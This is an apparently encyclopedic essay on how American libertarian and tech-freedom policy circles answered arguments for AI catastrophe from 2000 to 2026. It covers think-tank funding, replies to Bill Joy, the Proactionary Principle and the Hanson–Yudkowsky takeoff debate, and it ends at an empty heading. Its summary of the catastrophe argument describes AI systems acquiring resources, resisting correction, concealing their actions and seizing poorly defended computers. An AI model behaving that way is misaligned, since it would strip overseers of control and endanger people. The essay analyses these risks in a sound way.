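# Libertarian and tech-freedom policy circles and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, 2000–2026

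## Who these circles are and what they were arguing against

Since 2000, American libertarians and their allies in technology policy have disputed the catastrophe argument, the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill very many people or end human control, either through misuse or by acting against human intent. These tech-freedom circles are a loose set of think tanks, digital civil-liberties groups, economists, writers and investors. They share a distrust of government control over computing but otherwise have little in common.

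From 2023 they argued mainly against licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model. Congress passed no such requirement. By July 2025 Fortune (2025) judged that the worldview of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had "almost entirely displaced" the ethicists and safety researchers who had worked on AI policy under President Biden. Many in these circles had counted the Trump administration as an ally, but in June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the developer took both offline to comply (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Executives at companies that build frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) told Politico that such case-by-case oversight did more damage than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin,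 *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, 2026). By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was describing de facto licensing, in which the government controls releases as if developers needed a licence, though no law requires one.

The opponents of licensing won in Congress, but the White House gave them something close to licensing. This was partly because they were never one bloc, and because the most powerful of them did not have the most developed arguments.

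### The four strands

Most of the papers and testimony come from think tanks, mainly the Cato Institute, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the R Street Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, TechFreedom and the Abundance Institute. Staff move between them. Adam Thierer, their most prolific writer on AI, worked at Cato and Mercatus before joining R Street. They share the principle of permissionless innovation, which holds that people should by default be free to try new technology without prior approval, and that harms should be handled afterwards.

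Their money comes from several sources. Cato took in $74.3 million in the year to March 2026, according to the unaudited figures in Cato Institute's *Fiscal Year 2026 Financial Results*. Individuals gave $48.1 million, foundations $5.6 million and corporations $1.9 million, which was less than 3 percent of revenue. Some of the original donors may not be named, however. Grantable's *Cato Institute*, a summary of tax filings, lists Vanguard Charitable and Donors Trust among the largest grantmakers for 2024 and 2025, and both can pass on gifts without naming the original donor.

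R Street has quite different backers. Grantable's *R Street Institute* records $28.3 million in grants since 2018, of which $7.1 million came from the Hewlett Foundation, with the Knight Foundation a distant second. It also lists technology and telecommunications trade associations, but their grants in 2024 were under $20,000. Some of the foundation money has little to do with AI. Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* describes a $1.25 million grant in 2018 for work on how Congress operates.

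Technology companies fund several of the others. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog critical of large technology firms, found in *Google and the Koch Network* that Google and the network of donors around the industrialist Charles Koch had both funded Mercatus and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Its *Working the Refs* also counts TechFreedom among Google's beneficiaries. Google lists the Abundance Institute among the groups to which its American policy team gave most in 2025. The same list includes Access Now, a digital-rights organisation with very different politics, so being on it is poor evidence that a group supports Google's positions.

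The digital civil-liberties groups came to AI through their work on free speech and surveillance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), founded in 1990, won a case in the 1990s establishing that computer source code can count as protected speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) began by defending speech on university campuses and widened its work in 2022. Both are funded by private donations. They go to court more than the think tanks do, and they usually object that a particular AI rule would restrict what people may publish, read or build.

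A smaller group of academics and writers includes the George Mason University economists Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen, along with the magazine *Reason*. Hanson has argued in detail with believers in AI catastrophe since before most think tanks noticed the subject. Cowen, who chairs Mercatus, writes for a broad audience about growth and the costs of delay. The nonprofit Reason Foundation publishes *Reason*, which reports on regulation from an openly libertarian position.

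The investors arrived last and had the most money. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, which invests heavily in AI companies. They are associated with the accelerationists, an online movement that wants AI to be developed as fast as possible. The movement has few formal organisations, so *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) used Andreessen's 2023 manifesto to represent it. The paper found that the manifesto depicts a society in which entrepreneurs drive progress and regulators and sceptics obstruct it. The manifesto is mostly a statement of beliefs, whereas Thierer's reports discuss agencies, statutes and treaties at length.

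Outsiders use the label "libertarian" more freely than the groups themselves do. R Street Institute's *About R Street* refers to "classical liberal principles". Newspapers call the institute libertarian, and Carnegie Corporation's *R Street Institute* places it with the centre-right. EFF and FIRE present themselves as defenders of civil liberties, and EFF supports privacy and competition laws that Cato would oppose. Cowen has argued for "state capacity libertarianism", with government smaller in some areas and more capable in others. Andreessen and Horowitz describe their programme as an agenda for "little tech", meaning start-ups.

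Financial interest and principle are hardest to separate in that last phrase. A firm that owns stakes in young AI companies gains when entering the market costs little, and a believer in free markets wants low entry costs anyway. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes Andreessen as saying that some of those who call for AI regulation are chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". But a16z would also profit from the policy it supports. *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026) points out that Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, which is not little tech. David Sacks, another investor, held at least 449 AI investments by his own disclosure when he became Trump's adviser on AI, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group hostile to him.

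Cases where principle and donors' interests conflict are a better way to tell the two motives apart. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI proposed regulatory schemes of their own, and Thierer attacked Microsoft's. In June 2026 Anthropic responded to the loss of its models by saying that government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair statutory process, a power Thierer has opposed for years. He nonetheless objected to the administration's treatment of the company, and warned about "politically unfavored actors" in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Cato's Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, likewise asked for limits on the government's power to punish AI companies. Donors may still have acted out of self-interest, but these cases suggest that the think tanks were following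 a principle.

### The catastrophe argument, step by step

People who fear AI catastrophe disagree about timing and likelihood, but most versions of their case share a structure. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate two routes, one through misuse and accidents and one through systems with the wrong goals. Put together, the steps are these:

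1. Capability. AI systems become able to do things that are dangerous at scale, such as designing pathogens, breaking into computer networks or planning better than people can. On some versions a system also improves itself, each improvement making the next one easier.
2. Goals or misuse. Either people with bad intentions use these abilities, or the system itself pursues something its makers did not intend. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, and a system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, since both help it to reach that goal.
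3. Failure of control. Developers, rival systems and governments do not stop the harm in time. A misused model may already be on thousands of computers, and a capable system with the wrong goals may resist correction or conceal what it is doing.
4. Scale of harm. The result is mass death or a permanent loss of human control, and no later correction can make up for it.

The misuse route needs far less AI capability than the misaligned-goals route, which usually assumes systems that match or exceed people across most tasks. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to find medicines and had it generate designs for thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than known agents. That system had no goals of its own and was nowhere near human intelligence. Somebody would still have to make and deliver the chemicals.

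An objection may work against only one of the two routes, so it helps to know which step a critic disputes. Those who doubt the capability step ask whether machines can match human intelligence at all, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether current trends will last. Individual technologies tend to improve quickly and then level off, and Fisher and Severini think that people who call a transformation inevitable carry a heavy burden of proof. Hanson has a narrower doubt: he takes powerful AI seriously but disputes a fast takeoff, in which one system or project rapidly advances far beyond the rest of the world. Doubting AI's capability altogether had lost most of its practical use by June 2026, when Trump ordered the National Security Agency to decide which models had crossed a threshold of advanced cyber ability.

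Critics of the goals half of step 2 reply that software has no desires, or that a really intelligent machine would understand and respect human values. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist outside these circles, takes the latter view in an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. Her view does not fully answer the argument, because a system could understand human values and still act on the objective its training gave it. The argument depends on whether training reliably produces the intended objective. Defenders of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, answer the misuse half by appealing to marginal risk, the danger a released model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. This objection is empirical, and whether it holds can change with each generation of models.

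The most characteristically libertarian reply to the control step is that if many firms and countries have comparable systems, no single one can take over, and people will have many chances to notice trouble and step in. This reply is strongest when progress is gradual and spread out. It is weaker if competition pushes everyone to hand over control a little at a time, or if attackers need to succeed only once. On the scale of harm, critics say that disasters usually stay local and that societies adapt. This is true of nearly every past technology, but the other side says it will stop being true.

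One popular complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. It doesn't dispute any step of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the critics' claim that such talk caused the investment boom, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. The complaint comes mostly from scholars who want more regulation, so it has never suited the tech-freedom circles well.

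Their own most durable objections accept that AI may be dangerous but reject the proposed remedy. On the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer (2024) warned in September 2023 that policymakers were about to trade a hypothetical existential risk for "a very real existential risk", authoritarian control over computation and science. He also doubted that a global regulator could work, since many countries would refuse to join. His favourite precedent is Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life might end within the century unless a single world government held all the major weapons. The prediction failed, and Thierer is surely right that such a government would have brought its own dangers. But the world got through those decades with treaties and tight state control of nuclear material, which are quite different from permissionless innovation, and Thierer grants that treaties can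 help against some malicious uses of AI.

Step 4 is therefore important even to people who would rather argue about bureaucracy. In an article that the campaign group Encode reposted, Thierer describes the American approach to computing as "much more ex-post and responsive in character", meaning that the law acts after harm has happened. That is a serious alternative to prior approval for a faulty product or a biased hiring tool, but not for a catastrophe that leaves no one to sue or no court able to enforce a judgment. A consistent opponent of licensing has to argue that such catastrophes are too unlikely to base policy on, that a licence would not prevent them, or that the licensing power is the larger threat.

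### The policy tools

Six kinds of rule recur in these disputes.

| Tool | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A developer needs government permission before training or releasing a model | The federal digital regulator with licensing powers that Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2023 |
| Compute threshold | A rule applies only to models whose training used more than a set number of operations | Biden's 2023 executive order, which set a reporting duty at 10^26 operations |
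| Disclosure | A developer must publish or report its safety plans, tests or incidents | California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks |
| Liability | A court makes a developer pay after its model contributes to harm | A hospital sues a developer whose model helped criminals shut down its computers |
| Audits | An outside body checks whether a developer follows its safety rules | California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly independent audit |
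| Preemption | A federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject | The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Senate Republicans sought in 2025 |

A compute threshold only determines who must obey some other rule. People who distrust Washington would have to give it more power to restrain state legislatures through preemption. What counts as licensing is also less clear than the table suggests. Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. It states that nothing in the section containing this invitation authorises mandatory licensing. Whether the arrangement is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that declines.

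### What would count as influence

If a think tank publishes a paper against licensing and no licensing law passes, that doesn't show the paper had any effect. Better evidence would be that officials adopted a group's text, legislators changed their votes after its campaign, a government appointed its people, or a decision-maker gave its argument as a reason. Each of these is weaker evidence when large companies want the same result.

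*Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) recounts that Trump put off signing an earlier version of the June 2026 order in May, saying that he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. This is fair evidence that investors delayed the order and perhaps narrowed it, but not that they wrote the clause against licensing, which Tech Policy Press found in the May draft as well. Despite that clause, the administration restricted Anthropic's models ten days after the signing, so the order's text alone does not show how officials would act.

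Sacks served as the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, which gave the investors a direct voice that no think tank had, but he had left that post before the June controls. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* for the 2025 moratorium has 41 entries, including Cato, the Abundance Institute, a16z, Google, Meta and the Meat Institute, but the moratorium still failed. In the R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI*, Thierer blamed part of the trouble on a growing group of conservatives who were "fundamentally suspicious" of the benefits of technological innovation.

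## 2000–2007: replies to Bill Joy and the first singularity debates

The first catastrophe argument that these circles had to answer came from inside the computer industry. In April 2000, *Wired* magazine put on its cover an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He thought these technologies differed from nuclear weapons in two ways. They could copy themselves, so an engineered germ or a microscopic machine might keep multiplying after its maker had lost control of it. They would also need no rare materials or large facilities. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," Joy wrote, and he thought this put mass killing within reach of a small group or one angry person.

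Joy's case about intelligent machines was less developed. He expected human-level computing power by about 2030 and borrowed two accounts of what might follow. In the first, from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until switching them off would be suicide. In the second, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, robot industries in a completely free market bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans cannot afford to live. Neither account requires a machine with hostile goals. Moravec's is especially awkward for libertarians, because the market does the damage and government taxation keeps people alive for a while longer.

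Joy thought that leaving Earth would abandon most people, and that the defensive shield of tiny machines proposed by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler might itself attack the biosphere. He also cited David Forrest's argument that legal liability could not work here, since no developer could ever pay for destroying the biosphere. Joy instead proposed relinquishment, "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", though he never listed what humanity should give up. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which treaties later extended to other countries. He admitted that checking compliance would mean inspecting commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

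### The libertarian replies

Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* divided people by their attitude to change rather than by left and right. Supporters of dynamism want open-ended trial and error under a few general rules, while supporters of stasis want either to preserve an older order or to have experts steer towards a planned one. Postrel applied this distinction to Joy in her Reason reply, *Joy, to the World*, accusing him of wanting "a static world". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, later used Postrel's terms in the debate over AI safety.

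She wrote that the technologies "can be genuinely scary" and agreed with Joy that the danger lay in cheap, dispersed production and self-replication. But she objected that enforcement would require constant surveillance of every garage and basement on a planet of six billion people. She argued that China and India would keep developing nanotechnology for the wealth it promised, and that rich eccentrics would fund biotechnology that might save someone they loved. Since nobody can foresee every hazard, she wanted societies to build up knowledge and "a portfolio of resilient responses". As an example, she noted that the United States gave up biological weapons but kept its Centers for Disease Control.

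Resilience is a good answer to an epidemic that kills many people and then ends, but a much poorer one to Joy's worst case, in which nobody is left to recover. Postrel also summarised Moravec's story about robot competition without replying to it, and at one point she set "the killer robots" aside.

Ronald Bailey, *Reason*'s science correspondent, was more interested in who agreed with Joy. In February 2001 he attended a meeting of anti-globalisation activists in New York. He reported in his *Reason* article *Rage Against the Machines* that many of the speakers endorsed relinquishment. They favoured the precautionary principle, which requires developers to show that a technology is safe before using it. Bailey asked how anyone could prove a genetically modified crop safe if the principle also forbade field trials. He quoted the activist Martin Teitel as answering that this was the point and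 that the scientists "don't get to do it period". The answer is good evidence about Teitel's motives, but it doesn't bear on whether Joy was right about self-replication.

Not all of the replies were libertarian. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accepted that self-replication was a profound challenge but objected that Joy had left out how society shapes a technology as it develops. Not everyone in the tech-freedom world dismissed Joy, either. On Politech, the journalist Declan McCullagh's mailing list about politics and technology, Trei (2000), in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, urged readers to take the essay seriously and noted that Joy had "reputation capital to burn".

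### Reynolds's three options

Glenn Reynolds, a University of Tennessee law professor who also wrote the blog Instapundit, did the most detailed policy work. The Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank in California, released his paper on 20 November 2002, according to UPI's *Nano research should study consequences* (2002). Reynolds revised it for a Harvard law journal as *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003). He compared a ban, a military monopoly and light regulation of civilian research.

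He argued that a ban would fail in four ways. A narrow definition of nanotechnology would miss the research that leads up to the dangerous devices, while a broad one would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Researchers could hide the work, because its main tools were computers and microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. Officials would have to approve huge amounts of harmless research in advance. And unless the ban was perfect, the few who evaded it would have a monopoly.

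Military control was more feasible, but Reynolds thought it would make the technology more dangerous, since secret programmes get less outside scrutiny and practical testing. He cited the Atomic Energy Act as a warning, because it made some ideas secret from the moment anyone had them. In one case he described, a small company tried to patent an invention and learned that its own staff could not lawfully look at it without security clearance. He also disliked the idea of the Pentagon deciding who received a cure for ageing.

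Reynolds's preferred model for regulating nanotechnology was the early regulation of genetic engineering. In the 1970s biologists paused experiments that worried them, met at Asilomar in California and drew up safety guidelines. The National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the research it funded, then loosened them as the fears faded. Many companies followed the rules voluntarily. Reynolds wanted similar professional norms for nanotechnology, along with secure laboratories and a requirement that self-copying devices be unable to survive outside them. He considered letting only licensed professionals handle the riskiest devices, though he expected determined offenders to evade the restriction. He argued for modest regulation and rejected complete laissez-faire as politically unlikely "regardless of its merits".

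The precedent helps Reynolds less than he supposed. It began with a moratorium that held, so scientists can sometimes relinquish research for a time. The feared cancer epidemics were also, as Reynolds himself says, never a real threat, so the success of light rules in that case is weak evidence of how they would work against a real danger.

### Would a ban only help rogue states?

Reynolds considered a ban that stops 99.999 percent of nanotechnology research but misses a few projects sponsored by rogue states. He wrote that it would probably do as much harm as no ban at all, and that the rest of the world would have no countermeasures. This objection outlasted the rest of the debate.

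This depends first on how easily inspectors can find illicit work. Postrel cited Baghdad as proof that they could not. Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme from United Nations inspectors until 1995, but American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that it had destroyed its stockpiles years earlier. Joy's own example is weaker, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. But the United States did not leave itself defenceless by stopping, because it kept the medicine when it gave up the weapons. Reynolds's argument is strongest against a ban that does not distinguish between the two.

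It also assumes that a hidden project costs little and can manage alone. A few secret laboratories would lack the journals, suppliers and trained staff of an open industry, so they might take decades longer, and that delay would help people who used it to prepare. Reynolds conceded that conspicuous equipment would appear as the research advanced, but said, without explaining why, that a ban would have lost its credibility by then. He thought nuclear programmes were easier to control because they need large plants and scarce materials. Training a frontier AI model looks more like his nuclear case than his nanotechnology case because it takes a vast data centre full of specialised chips, although copying a finished model is cheap and easy to hide.

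Joy had anticipated some of this. By his account, the United States abandoned biological weapons because they took enormous effort to create but would be easy to copy, so a rich country that invented them would be doing the work for rogue states and terrorists. This reverses the rogue-state argument, provided that the rogue state could not have made the invention itself. Joy also told Walker in an interview that disaster could follow from good or bad intent, and could begin in "a nation, a company, a group, or an individual". If accidents are a large part of the risk, speeding up research in friendly countries adds to it.

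Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin wanted regulation rather than relinquishment. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) called for a political movement to regulate the motives that designers give to intelligent machines. In his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, he accepted that some designers would cheat and argued that the best defence was to build law-abiding AIs that could find and eliminate the others, a task he called very difficult but necessary. The libertarians also relied on defensive technology, but Hibbard would have used it to enforce a law they opposed.

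### The Proactionary Principle

Max More, a philosopher who ran the Extropy Institute, tried to turn these objections into a general rule. The rule came out of an online meeting the institute held in 2004, where Bailey was among the keynote participants. *The Proactionary Principle* placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Under it, decision-makers should count the benefits a restriction would forgo and the harm it might do, treat technological risks like natural ones, and consider restrictions only where the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity".

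Max More's argument was strong against the strictest forms of the precautionary principle, which would forbid any activity until somebody proves it harmless. He pointed out that such a rule could have stopped chlorinated water and X-rays. His examples are much weaker objections to the milder version in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, which covers only serious or irreversible damage and asks that precautions be cost-effective.

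Max More's Proactionary Principle has conflicting implications for an AI catastrophe. It ranks irreversible harms above temporary ones, and threats to human life above threats to the environment alone. But it also ranks immediate threats above distant ones and more certain threats above less certain ones, and in 2004 an AI catastrophe was both distant and uncertain. The principle also tells readers to choose the measure with the highest expected value, weighting each outcome by its probability. By that calculation, even a small chance of extinction could justify a burdensome restriction. More's requirement of "significant probability" rules out that argument, but he never said what probability counts as significant, and most of the disagreement about AI is over that number.

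Max More also preferred the common law, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause, to prohibitions in advance, and referred readers to Sam Kazman, a lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Joy had already raised the difficulty with this in his footnote about liability. For ordinary products, More's position was less strict than this suggests. He later wrote in a Terasem journal that regulatory agencies, "if involved", should use his principle instead of the precautionary one.

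### Did they doubt the singularity?

These writers' own statements mostly contradict the idea that they rejected regulation because they thought the predictions were science fiction, though some do so more strongly than others. "Singularity" was the usual word at the time for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves too fast for anyone to foresee what happens next.

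Max More fully accepted that the danger was real. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 7 May 2000), he ranked runaway AI and nanotechnology far above genetic engineering as threats. He wrote that "we cannot prevent the rise of non-biological intelligence" and put the chances of global relinquishment at "practically zero". He thought people should merge with the machines and open societies should hurry to build defences. But he doubted that progress would come in a single take-off. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes him as expecting "a series of surges" that slow down again.

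He went further than most of his allies would have, writing that relinquishment would not necessarily be the ethical choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress above "mere survival". Evidence about rogue states or inspections could not settle this disagreement about values.

Bailey moved towards the catastrophe argument. In July 2001, according to Foresight Institute's *Commentary from Reason on RAFI report*, he worried that fear of nanotechnology would bring "authoritarian repression" of research. By September 2007 he was reporting from a conference of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that wanted to ensure any superhuman AI would be friendly to people. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) relayed the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's version of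 the self-preservation argument and called it "a reasonable question" whether such systems were too dangerous to release. One speaker suggested that only governments should own them. Bailey answered that governments were themselves "superhuman psychopaths" and that nobody could permanently stop others from building AI in secret. He concluded that everyone should therefore "hope for and support" the institute's efforts to build a friendly AI first.

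Reynolds treated nanotechnology as a real danger, and in December 2001 he was urging policymakers to do more about it, according to the Foresight Institute (2002), on whose board he sat. In his review of Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, quoted in Zenpundit's *A Point of Singularity*, he called Kurzweil's forecast "a plausible future". But in 2003 he thought it "not obvious" that intelligence has much to do with world domination, since the people who run the world did not get there by being clever. He was doubting whether clever machines could take control, not whether anyone could build them. His joke about politicians is weak support for that doubt, because humans dominate other animals largely through intelligence.

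Postrel made no forecast about AI in her reply to Joy, so her acceptance covers only biotechnology and nanotechnology. The clearest sceptic was Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. On Econlib (2007) he recommended an essay by More on the Proactionary Principle and recalled his own defence of "blanket skepticism about supposedly impending disasters". A reader could therefore support More's policy without sharing his beliefs about machines. This made the principle useful to more people, but it also let those who disagreed about the size of the risk avoid discussing it.

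### The Extropians and Peter Thiel

The people who came to fear AI most started out in the same circles as the people who opposed controls on it. Max More had co-founded *Extropy* magazine in 1988, and the Extropy Institute grew out of it. He used "extropy" to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve, roughly the opposite of entropy. The institute's mailing lists attracted people who wanted longer lives, smarter minds and less government. When Joy's essay appeared, one member dismissed its content as "pretty standard Luddite stuff" (*Re: Luddites are everywhere!*, 2000). In a message quoted by Lorrey in *Re: Bill Joy interviewed in Salon* (2000), someone complained that Joy did not understand "spontaneous orders", the libertarian idea that economies arise from human action without anyone designing them.

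Eliezer Yudkowsky joined these discussions as a teenager in the 1990s and helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000. Robin Hanson, who later became his best-known critic on the speed of AI progress, belonged to the same circle. Early on, Yudkowsky argued more with optimists than with libertarians. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), he complained that Kurzweil devoted himself to predicting the singularity and gave no thought to influencing it. Yudkowsky wanted a private group to solve the technical problem before anybody built a dangerous machine. His plan needed no law, licence or treaty, which helps explain why *Reason*'s correspondent could endorse it.

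It also appealed to Peter Thiel, the libertarian investor who had co-founded PayPal. He became an early large donor to the institute and gave it more than $1 million over the years. At the institute's 2009 conference, he listed seven possible futures and asked the audience which worried them most. In Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, Bailey estimated that about 5 percent chose killer robots and 30 percent chose a singularity that takes too long to arrive. Thiel also worried most about a late singularity. Without rapid technological progress, he said, rich countries would not grow fast enough to meet their needs, and Americans might have to save 40 percent of their incomes and retire at 80.

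By 2025 Thiel was treating the people he had funded as a threat. In private lectures in San Francisco that autumn, recordings of which leaked, he argued that the Antichrist would now be a "Luddite" who wanted to stop all science, and he offered Yudkowsky as an example of the type. Yudkowsky had by then spent two years calling for an international halt to advanced AI. Thiel opposed a halt partly because he believed, as he had said in 2009, that progress outside computing had stalled for decades and that societies without growth turn on themselves. He had also come to think that only something like a world government could enforce a halt, and that it would win power by promising safety from catastrophe. He had listed a "one-world totalitarian state" as a possible future in 2009, but it was not the one he said he feared most then. His venture firm also invests in AI companies, which gives him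 a financial reason to oppose a halt, although his fear of stagnation goes back well before the current boom.

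## 2008–2016: Robin Hanson's case against a sudden takeoff

Most of the libertarians who answered Bill Joy attacked his remedy, but Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed a step in the catastrophe argument. He did not believe that one project's machine could race ahead of everyone else's. He did expect machines to take over most human work, perhaps within a century, and to change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did.

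### Growth as a series of modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Output seemed to have grown at a few steady rates, each lasting until a much faster one replaced it. His doubts about a sudden takeoff did not come from a belief in slow progress. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has studied the same history, credits Hanson as the first to look at output rather than population over such a long period. The figures below come from the model he preferred.

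| Mode | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The first row measures the size of the largest animal brains, which Hanson used as a stand-in for growth before there were people.

Hanson estimated how fast the next mode would grow by assuming that its speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each ratio in the last column gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million-fold in a year, and Hanson thought growth on this scale would run into physical limits within a few decades at most. He was much less sure when the new mode would start. Depending on which earlier mode he used for comparison,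 it was already overdue or might not come until about 2120.

These numbers rest on little evidence, because human history contains only two such switches and most of the early output figures are guesses based on guesses about population. When Hanson refitted his preferred model using only the data up to 1900, it forecast that output would grow 22-fold over the following century, but output actually grew 37-fold. In the full model, industry overtakes the older economy in 2020, which implies world growth of more than 5 percent a year by then. Actual growth has been closer to 3 percent. The data can support about as much as Hanson claimed in the abstract of a later version, where he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode within the next century.

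His account of what would cause the switch is more persuasive than the curve-fitting. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for engineers in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argued that no improvement to a single industry could do it. Even radical nanotechnology, which had worried Joy, would only make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and that was less than a tenth of the American economy. Wages made up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, explains why replacing workers would matter so much. Factories can already double the stock of machines in weeks or months, but extra machines are of little use without people to work with them, and people take decades to raise and train. If factories could also make the workers, the whole economy could double every month or so under standard growth theory.

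Hanson thought the most likely route to human-level AI was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. This would not require anyone to understand intelligence. Emulations that were cheap to copy could set off explosive economic growth even if they were no smarter than people. That growth could be as fast as anything Yudkowsky feared, but it would happen across an economy of competing firms.

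### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky shared the blog Overcoming Bias, where they argued in November and December 2008 about a fast takeoff, or "foom". Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected the posts in a 730-page book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In the Swedish mathematician Häggström's (2013) fair summary, Hanson thought the scenario quite unlikely, Yudkowsky thought it reasonably likely if civilisation lasted long enough, and both accepted that they might be wrong.

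Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until it can undercut most industries at once. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. He described the nearest real case, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson thought Engelbart had the key ideas, but that most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

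Yudkowsky's best reply was that Engelbart's tools did not improve the human brains that designed them. He thought nearly all of history had followed this pattern. Natural selection produced cats, and brains produced science, but selection and the structure of the brain hardly changed in return. An AI able to rewrite its own code would be changing the very system that made the improvements. He compared it to a wheelbarrow whose speed depends on how far someone has already pushed it, so that steady effort produces exponential motion. A weak AI would get nowhere because it could not find useful changes to make, but above some threshold, each improvement would help it find the next.

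The obvious objection is that returns might diminish, with each gain taking far more work than the one before. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on human ancestors, and that equal steps towards human intelligence do not seem to have taken longer and longer. Hanson complained that this was a new and untested theory, whereas economists had spent decades studying which innovations raise growth rates. Yudkowsky called his comparison with evolution "mere analogic reasoning", though he said he had other grounds for his view.

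Much of the disagreement was about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought it was mostly accumulated knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than two decades entering millions of commonsense facts, largely by hand. On his view, no small team could suddenly pull ahead, because it would have to gather all that knowledge first. Yudkowsky thought the design of the mind mattered more. He argued that people overlook how much the brain contributes because every human has one, whereas telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment does not make it a scientist. He thought a few deep insights might be enough to make a mind powerful, and that one group might find them first.

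They also disagreed about whether the leader's gains would reach its rivals. Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leaks of information, shared technical standards and reliance on other firms' products narrow the gap, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. He noted that the first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every other, but that farming and industry had spread far more evenly, and he attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He wrote that Engelbart was happy to share the mouse with fellow scientists, but that AI projects with conflicting values would have less reason to cooperate. He also suggested that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

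Hanson doubted that one project could outrun the whole world economy. He argued that every innovator draws on everyone else's work and that no group of toolmakers had ever escaped this dependence. Yudkowsky pointed to human brains, which came to dominate the planet without trading with other species. This is a real precedent, and Hanson's examples from business do not address it. But the takeover by humans was slow, and chimpanzees could not copy human advances or recruit the people who made them, as rival laboratories can. The precedent therefore shows that a large gap in ability can be decisive, but not that a gap of that size could open between one laboratory and the others.

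### *Superintelligence* and *The Age of Em*

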